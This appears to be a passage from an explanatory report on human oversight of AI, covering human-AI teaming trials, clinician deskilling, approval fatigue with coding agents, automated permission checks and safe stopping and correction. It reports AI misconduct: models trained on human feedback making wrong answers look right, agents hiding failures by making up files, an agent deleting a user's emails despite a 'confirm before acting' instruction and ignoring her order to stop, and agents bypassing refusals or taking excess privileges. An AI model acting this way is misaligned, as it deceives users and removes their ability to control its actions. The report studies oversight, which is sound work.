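In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although organisations often assume it will beat both. It tended to fall short of the better one in tasks that involved decisions, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The combination also tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better.

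Sánchez reports a trial from the same year in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with the help of GPT-4, then a leading language model. The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, well below the 92 percent that GPT-4 scored alone. The researchers suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test these explanations. If the second explanation is right, judging a case before seeing the model's answer could make results worse when the model is better than its user.

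The results are better when AI helps doctors find something in an image. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 59.1 percent of patients when they used AI and 46.6 percent when they didn't. A large Swedish trial of mammography also found more cancers with AI. But at Zhou's own hospital, the adenoma detection rates were 40.1 percent with AI and 41.8 percent without, and her unit stopped using the software.

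These trials don't contradict the meta-analysis, because they compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. They don't test whether a doctor with AI does better than AI alone, and software can't perform a colonoscopy by itself. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, the doctor without AI is the right comparison. The comparison with AI alone matters when an organisation could let the system decide but has added a person as a safeguard.

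Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images because it marks a spot that the doctor can inspect quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of the trials he reviews tested this directly, but it fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easy to check.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes another condition, that the doctor and the model make their mistakes on different cases. If each misses 20 percent of cancers and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. If they find the same cancers difficult, the full 20 percent may get past both, in which case the second reader catches none that the first missed.

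A hospital could measure this overlap by having doctors and the AI read the same images separately. But automation bias can increase the overlap once they work together. In the eye-tracking study, readers working alone missed 29 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed, but they missed 61 percent when they could see the AI's marks. Separate readings would therefore make the combination of doctor and AI look safer than it is.

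### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Some AI errors are hard to catch because training has made them persuasive. Developers commonly train language models with human feedback, where people rate the model's answers and the model learns to give answers that rate highly. This improves the answers as long as the raters can tell good ones from bad. If they can't, the model can get higher ratings by making wrong answers look right.

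Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen without anyone intending it. They had people judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems, giving them a few minutes for each. After training with human feedback, the model was no better at either task, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs. The model is now old, and judges with more time might have done better.

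Later findings support the same conclusion, though less directly. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the more accurate models tended to give less useful justifications. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They also cite work on agents that hid their failures, for example by making up files or replacing a source they could not open.

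They argue that tired reviewers could make this worse. Suppose a company counts each approval of an agent's work as a success and trains the next version on these approvals. If tired reviewers approve 90 percent of confident summaries but only 80 percent of those that mention a doubt, the training will favour leaving out doubts, including justified ones. The next version is then harder to review, so its approvals are even weaker evidence that the work was good.

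Mitchell and colleagues argue this but did not test it. Their argument depends on companies training on careless approvals without checking them against anything else. A company could avoid much of the problem by training only on approvals from reviewers whose ability to catch errors it has measured, which is close to what the paper recommends.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers might also lose the ability to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only the procedures done without AI, from roughly three months before the software was introduced and three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

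Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5, remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Total procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also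 had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

Another reason for caution is that detection on the days with AI, at 25.3 percent, was also lower than before the software arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. If AI normally helps, something else may have reduced detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

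A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. They counted procedures in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
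|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than before they had it. A modest loss is still possible, because the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have been anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. In the Polish study the odds were 31 percent lower, but for finding adenomas rather than large polyps.

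Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore be temporary. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading word, because the doctors would still have the skill but use it less while they expect help. That would still be a problem when the software fails.

Mitchell and colleagues claim much more broadly that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the rare times they have to take over. Someone who approves an agent's steps all day gets little practice looking for evidence or weighing alternatives.

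The evidence doesn't establish this as a general law. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers who find approving an agent's work stultifying, and a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that reviewers catch fewer errors over time. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise actions well.

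The argument is more convincing for people who have never done the work without AI. Even the inexperienced doctors in Norway had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so we cannot tell from the result what happens to someone who uses the software from the start of her career. A new employee who has only ever checked AI letters may not know that housing officers keep notes of telephone calls, so she won't notice that the note about Mrs Marsh's payment plan is missing.

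Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. This need not take much extra time. If a rent letter takes 20 minutes by hand and 10 with the tool, including the check, writing every tenth letter by hand raises the time for ten letters from 100 minutes to 110.

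## Why does a required click often fail as oversight?

Suppose the housing association requires an employee to click "Approve" for every letter its AI tool writes. The click protects Mrs Marsh only if the letter has not gone out yet, the employee can tell what is wrong with it, and the employee actually checks it. Telling reviewers to pay more attention helps only when they approve letters out of habit without checking them.

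### Late clicks

Suppose the tool emails its letters itself, and the approval prompt appears once it has finished:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The tool emails the letter to all 64 households in Elm Court |
| 10:02 | A neighbour reads about Mrs Marsh's debt and her stay in hospital |
| 10:05 | The employee sees the letter and the question "Approve?" |
| 10:06 | She notices the mailing list and clicks "No" |

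The letter went out before the prompt appeared, so neither answer could change what the neighbour knows. Her "No" can still usefully record an objection or start a repair, such as an apology to Mrs Marsh.

Zhong and colleagues make the same point about agents that change files directly. The damage is already done by the time the user reviews the changes. The file system they built to prevent this also stops the agent from accepting changes on the user's behalf.

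A user may believe that an agent will wait for her approval when nothing forces it to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text that the agent could fail to follow. A confirmation prompt reliably comes before an action only if separate software blocks the action until the user has answered.

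The agent may also change the action after the reviewer approves it but before carrying it out. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient that the reviewer saw, and check again if any changes.

### Blind clicks

In a blind click, the person approves an action while it can still be stopped but has no means of judging it. The Cigna doctors who signed denials without the patient files did this, as does a user whose prompt shows a command but not its effects. One way to recognise a blind click is to ask whether a conscientious person with unlimited time would still have to guess how to answer the same prompt. If so, paying more attention would not help.

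For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115. Many interviewees understood what they could observe, such as an agent's output, but not what the agent did out of view. One approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

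Blind prompts may also encourage habitual clicking. Reading prompts takes time, so a sensible reviewer stops reading them if they never reveal an error. She may then click through a prompt that does reveal one.

### Anthropic's test of habitual clicks

Coding agents are useful for studying approval fatigue because they ask for approval so often. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

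In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people answer such prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

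The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, the automated check that replaces most prompts in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one side stopped, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
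| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5 percent of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case the decline overstates the effect of fatigue.

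Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They may have picked up the habit of approving in their own work. Some may not have recognised the danger, although Anthropic calls it clear, and they too would have approved without seeing the risk.

The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and several practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention when an agent runs in a controlled environment. But people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual.

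Anthropic also had an interest in showing that prompts work badly, because it was arguing for a product change. It published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. However, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March, reports that auto mode's check blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work.

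The gap between 14 and 89 percent seems too large for these objections to reverse. But 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each for how much harm the agent did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have had riskier tasks, which weakens the comparison.

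### What a high approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone can't show how many approvals are reflexive.

Let *b* be the share of requests that a user should refuse. As before, *w* and *r* are the shares of wrong and right requests that she stops. Her approval rate is

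1 − *b* × *w* − (1 − *b*) × *r*

If three requests in a hundred are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses those three and approves 97 percent. A reviewer who refuses three at random also approves 97 percent, but stops only 3 percent of the bad requests on average. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer is examining the requests. Auto mode allows 99.6 percent of ordinary actions, but that doesn't mean it fails to examine them.

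Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic put it at 93 percent in March. The higher figure in August could mean that users had become less attentive or that the agent was making fewer bad requests. To tell which, someone has to know which requests were bad, as the vendor did in the experiment.

When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single actions. This shows that people who approve nearly every command are still willing to say no. The higher rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer might reject a plan because she prefers another design, even if every step is safe.

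Developers' reasons for interrupting agents fit this pattern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 percent), compared with 34 percent who stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A reviewer can see a misunderstanding in the agent's plan but may miss it when looking at single commands.

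### How developers decide

Wu and colleagues studied whether people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. A careful code review can miss an action such as reading a password file, which may leave no trace in the code. The researchers asked about seven types of action, including installing software, running destructive commands and reading sensitive files.

Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Thirty-six percent of developers often let an agent use the internet and outside services without close review, the highest share for any type of action. The lowest was 21 percent, for actions involving secrets and other sensitive files.

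Developers who knew about the risks did not approve actions more carefully. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had heard of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because heavy users both hear more stories and click more. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more frequent approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

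The survey does not show that warnings make people careless. It took place at one point in time, so it cannot show which came first, and it relies on developers' own accounts of their habits. Wu and colleagues also point out that quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action. For example, it is reasonable for a developer to only glance at a request to search public documentation.

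Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of code changes, were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands, changes to live systems, or access to secrets and private data. Diffs may help by giving developers something concrete to check, or people who read diffs may simply be more careful.

The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that people ration their attention. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions:

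- 48 percent said they read requests carefully
- 34 percent said they skim them
- 21 percent said they approve by default
- 34 percent said they had become less careful over time
- 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

Rationing attention is sensible if the prompt makes the risk visible, but it fails when a dangerous command looks routine. Respondents may also overstate how carefully they review. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, while only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The groups and settings differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to judge a review by the reviewer's own account of it.

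Deadlines also weaken review. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the code and shipped it once it worked in a test. An employer who requires approvals but sets such deadlines should expect reviewers to click approve without reading the work.

Even a refusal may restrict the agent less than the user thinks. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to distinguish refusing one action, such as reading a password file, from ruling out every approach that needs the password.

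### Rules written in advance

People who tire of answering prompts could decide once and let software apply the decision. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

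One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
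|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18 | 60% |
| AI model decided first | 44 | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. It was less certain that they did worse than the group with the AI model. Yan had added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

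Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day.

Private information is the clearest example. Neither action in this category had been requested, so a "never" rule would have blocked both without hindering the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that was asked to approve every action. Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants could not know in advance which actions a rule would cover, but it postponed the decision until the assistant asked.

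Yan's data don't show why people who wrote rules beforehand approved more. These people saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so they answered a different selection of requests. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so it would not have been possible to tell from their feelings which group had the weakest protection.

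The experiment is therefore better evidence against "ask" as a default than against rules. With a narrow rule, such as "never email anyone outside the housing association", the user doesn't need to click again for each decision. Yan suggests that a system could propose such rules based on a user's repeated approvals, then ask the user to confirm the rules. This is risky if the user approved out of habit. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a preference, and a tired user might confirm the proposed rule just as quickly.

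Developers write rules for Claude Code, often to get rid of permission prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered programs that can run almost any code. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoided approval fatigue by starting with all permission prompts switched off.

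### When approvals work better

None of this shows that approvals are useless. In some experiments, people stopped far more harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did:

| Experiment | Harmful requests each person saw | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1, in some cases after 50 or more others | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
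| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The tasks and participants differed too much for a strict comparison. Still, people did better when sessions were short, harmful requests were common, and the prompt described the action in terms they could understand.

Harmful requests are rare in real work, so reviewers easily get into the habit of approving. An organisation can counter this habit by asking for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous. If it asks about all of them, one prompt in 500 concerns a dangerous action. If software clears 950 harmless actions and the agent asks only about the other 50, the share rises to one in 25, which gives the reviewer a better reason to read each prompt.

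In Yan's experiment, asking people to approve fewer actions did not by itself make them more careful. One group saw prompts for all 18 actions. For the other group, an AI model had removed eight harmless actions, so seven of the ten remaining prompts concerned unrequested actions. The second group still blocked no more of the unrequested actions than the first, though a session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter.

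The wording of a prompt also affects whether a reviewer notices a problem. "Send letter to Elm Court residents?" is easy to approve, but the problem is hard to miss in "This will tell 64 households that Mrs Marsh owes rent and was in hospital." In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a statement of consequences also answered 82 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57 percent for those who saw an ordinary prompt.

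But participants found the better prompts more work, rating the workload at 43 on a scale from 0 to 100 with the consequence statement and 27 with the ordinary prompt. Each decision took them about 33 seconds, so 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, while five prompts would take less than three minutes. An organisation that wants people to read consequences therefore has to choose which actions need a prompt.

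The plan is a good place for a required click, because the user knows what she wants and can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted it to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Approving a plan is not enough, because the agent still chooses how to carry it out. Anthropic describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account, and auto mode detected the mismatch. A person approving a plan to "set up billing access" would have had no reason to object.

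The other good place for an approval is therefore just before a step that is hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it, with stronger warnings where recovery is difficult. Deleting the only copy of a file needs a prompt, but deleting a file that has a backup may not.

### Should automated checks replace routine approvals?

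Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode's check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent cannot use them to get an action allowed.

The check still makes mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison points out that in Anthropic's experiment it would have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. In March it had missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Yan also cites an outside test in which automated permission systems missed some actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

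In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might respond by overwriting the project's shared history. The check has to infer from the request and the command whether the user approved that action. The best argument for asking the user is that she knows what she meant.

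Whether auto mode should replace routine prompts depends on how carefully people review them. In March Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August Anthropic argued that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested. These claims are compatible because the August comparison is with how people typically answer prompts. A reviewer who stops 95 percent of dangerous commands does better than auto mode's check, but an employer can't assume its reviewers will do that well.

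Auto mode also lets agents do more, which gives them more opportunities to cause harm. In the experiment, the testers let through 86 percent of dangerous commands, while the check let through 11 percent. If those rates held in practice, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands to carry out as many as it would with human approval. Anthropic reports that its business customers complete about 25 percent more code changes with auto mode, far short of an eightfold increase. However, this comparison only counts commands, and a single command can do enormous damage.

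In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22 percent refused to give blanket permission and preferred that the agent ask each time. This is reasonable for someone who runs an agent occasionally and reads each request, but it may give someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day more of a feeling of control than actual control.

Hossain and colleagues propose that software should block what it can clearly identify as a violation, while a person decides cases with missing evidence and the screen shows what is missing. Claude Code's auto mode does something similar by going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

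Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on) is sound, but it assumes they can still review carefully. A developer who has approved 50 routine commands that morning may approve the production change the same way. If an automated check has handled the routine commands, the production change may be the only prompt she sees all day. She might then read it more carefully, although Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

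## What must a reviewer be able to stop and correct?

A reviewer who finds an error may need to do anything from delaying one output to changing the system that produced it. Each intervention requires a technical means and permission to use it:

| Intervention | Technical means | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A queue that releases nothing until someone answers | To delay one letter |
| Edit | A draft that the reviewer can change before it goes out | To alter what the association tells a tenant |
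| Reject | A refusal that also blocks further attempts | To leave the task to a person |
| Halt the system | A stop control that works without the AI tool's cooperation | To interrupt work for every tenant |
| Reverse the effect | Old versions, refunds, access to other records | To change other departments' data |
| Notify those affected | A list of everyone who received the output | To admit a mistake on the association's behalf |
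| Fix the cause | Access to the tool's inputs, settings or code | To change the tool for all its users |

While Mrs Marsh's letter is still in the queue, the employee needs only the first three. Holding is the easiest because it commits the employee to nothing, but the association has to decide what happens if nobody answers. A rent letter can wait until Monday, but a long hold on a request for urgent treatment is as bad for the patient as a refusal.

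Editing an output can leave the same error elsewhere. If the employee changes £1,860 to £1,560, the letter is right, but the tool's own record may still contain the old figure. Giving the tool the missing payment and having it rewrite the letter is safer, although she then has to check the new version. A rejection should also specify what happens next, for example that a housing officer will phone Mrs Marsh. Otherwise the tool may try something else, as one coding agent did after its user had refused several requests.

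### Controls that people will use

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses "intervention" only for a temporary change, such as pausing a system or altering its decision in one case. An emergency stop shuts the system down, and a reconfiguration changes it permanently.

Herrmann uses the brake assistant in lorries to show why people need an option between leaving a system on and switching it off. Cars joining a motorway may cut in closely and trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the assistant off and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. The assistant then resumes and signals that it is back on.

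When deciding whether a paused system should resume automatically, the designer should ask which state would be safer if everyone forgot about the pause. Automatic resumption makes sense for a lorry's brake assistant because the lorry is usually safer with it on. Restarting automatically would be a bad idea for a letter tool that somebody paused because it was telling neighbours about a tenant's debts.

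Herrmann also describes what a good control requires. Users need enough information to decide whether to intervene and to foresee the effect. They must be able to reach the control quickly, end the intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary. Everyone affected should be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends, and the system should record it, preferably with the user's reason. For the housing association, this could mean a "Hold" button beside each letter, a label showing colleagues who is holding it and until when, and a box for the reason.

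These requirements are sensible but largely untested. Herrmann acknowledges that they do not come from empirical studies, and he knows of no complete interface that meets them.

Records of interventions can also show when people should repair the system instead of continuing to intervene. If almost everyone who uses an office coffee machine turns the knob for a weaker cup, the preset is too strong. Likewise, if employees keep adding missing payments to rent letters, someone should connect the tool to the payment records.

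### Stopping safely

Stopping a system can do more harm than letting it continue. Suppose the housing association is paying 200 contractors and someone stops the run after 120 payments because the amounts look wrong. The other 80 contractors are still waiting for their money. If the system kept no record of each payment, nobody knows which contractors these are, and restarting from the beginning would pay the first 120 twice.

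A half-finished data migration is worse in some ways. Some tenants' records are in the new database and the rest are in the old one. If staff keep using both, one person may update one copy of a record while a colleague relies on the other.

A stopping state is safe if the system can remain in it without causing further harm and people know how to continue or go back. A payment run can stop safely between two payments if it has recorded the completed ones. If each payment has a unique number, the bank can also refuse duplicates after a restart. In a migration, each tenant's record should move completely or not at all, and staff should know which database to use until the move is finished.

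Stopping a system safely may take further action. A driverless car on a motorway has to get out of the traffic before it stops. A tool that sorts repair requests can stop after any request, but if nobody takes over, a report of a gas leak will sit unread in the queue.

Suppose a system does harm at a rate of *h* per minute and will reach its next safe state in *t* minutes. If stopping immediately would cause damage *S*, and stopping at the safe state would cause none, an immediate stop is better when

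*h* × *t* > *S*

If the payment run causes £60 of harm per minute and the current batch ends in two minutes, waiting costs £120. If stopping mid-batch would create £300 of work, the employee should let the batch finish. With ten minutes left, waiting would cost £600, so she should stop it at once. Smaller batches reduce this problem because the run reaches a safe state sooner.

Few people can make this calculation in an emergency, so the designer should do it beforehand and offer both "Stop after this batch" and "Stop now". Making stops cheap also makes people more willing to use them. Sterz and colleagues hold that a reviewer who can stop a process has real causal power even if stopping is expensive, but Herrmann points out that people tend to let a process run rather than use an emergency stop when the interruption and restart are expensive.

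### Undoing and compensating

Undoing an error restores the earlier state, as when someone restores yesterday's version of a file. Some effects can't be undone, and the most anyone can do is try to make up for the harm. For example, the association can apologise for an email it sent to 64 households, but they will still remember what they read.

The difference determines where the review point must lie:

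| Effect | Remedy afterwards | Latest review point |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a file | Restore the old version | Before anyone relies on the new one or the old one expires |
| Changed database record | Restore the record and correct any copies | Before another program acts on it |
| Scheduled bank payment | Ask for the money back | Before the bank processes it |
| Sent email | Send a correction and an apology | Before it goes out |
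| Denied treatment | Pay for it later or treat the patient late | Before the denial takes effect |

The reviewer has to finish while the output can still be stopped. If the post leaves at five o'clock and letters wait two hours for a reviewer, a letter that the tool writes at four will go out unchecked unless something holds it back. When people can't undo an effect, the system should wait for the reviewer's answer however long it takes, and meanwhile default to whatever does the least harm.

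Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the medical news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although she could not dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

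If a doctor needs two days to review such a case, the better default is for the insurer to keep paying during the review. The insurer then pays for two unneeded days if the patient was ready to leave. But if it stops paying and she wasn't ready, she may go home too soon and get worse, which no later payment can undo.

Preparation can also make a wrong decision easier to correct. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who ignores an AI system's warning about a failing pump to find out whether it is right. She can take this risk if she has a spare pump ready.

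### Correcting the copies

Suppose the employee corrects the debt in Mrs Marsh's letter on Monday but leaves £1,860 in the tool's record. Overnight, three other systems copy that figure. The legal team's program marks her for eviction proceedings because she seems to owe three months' rent. A debt collection agency adds a fee of £90. A reference service tells other landlords that she is three months behind. On Thursday Mrs Marsh phones to ask why a debt collector wants £1,950.

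A full correction takes several steps:

1. Pause the overnight copying and any action based on the figure, including the eviction proceedings.
2. Correct the original record. If the employee starts with a copy, the next update may overwrite her correction with the old figure.
3. Find the copies from a log of what each system received. A search for "1,860" would find neither the eviction mark nor the words "three months behind".
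4. Correct each copy and whatever followed from it. The legal program may not remove the eviction mark by itself when the debt falls, and the agency has to cancel its fee.
5. Tell everyone who received the wrong information, including any landlord who asked for a reference, and ask them to confirm that they have corrected it. Mrs Marsh should know who received it too.
6. Restart the copying and check all four records the next morning.
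7. Find out why the error happened. The tool received the rent charges but not the payments, so the association has to add the payments and look for other tenants who had paid part of their rent.

The association could easily miss a copy. If it has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the three, and the chances are independent, it will find them all only 73 percent of the time. An identifier that stays with the figure when it is copied would make the search much more reliable.

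Even a perfect search may come too late. If a landlord has refused Mrs Marsh a flat because of the reference and someone else has moved in, correcting the reference won't get her the flat.

The employee also can't complete these steps alone. She may be able to change the rent record, but the legal team controls the eviction mark, and the agency and the reference service are separate organisations. The association's contracts with those two organisations should state how quickly they must correct data and whom they must tell. Otherwise the employee will have to rely on their goodwill to correct errors she has found.

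### Formal and practical authority

A reviewer's formal authority is what the rules allow her to do, while her practical authority is what she can do without a manager overruling her or punishing her for it.

Ofqual's outside advisers had no formal authority to change how the grading algorithm was used in 2020. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Four days after students received their A-level results, Ofqual abandoned the algorithm and gave them their teachers' grades where these were higher. This corrected the grades, but some students had already lost university places.

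From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Employment advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

The dispute over naviHealth also concerns practical authority. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to US public insurance for older people. It uses nH Predict, which compares a patient with six million others in a database to predict how long she will need to stay in a nursing home.

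Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that set targets for case managers. The total stays of a case manager's patients were supposed to be within 3 percent of the algorithm's prediction in 2022, and within 1 percent in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for at most 101. If one of them needed five extra days of antibiotics, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early.

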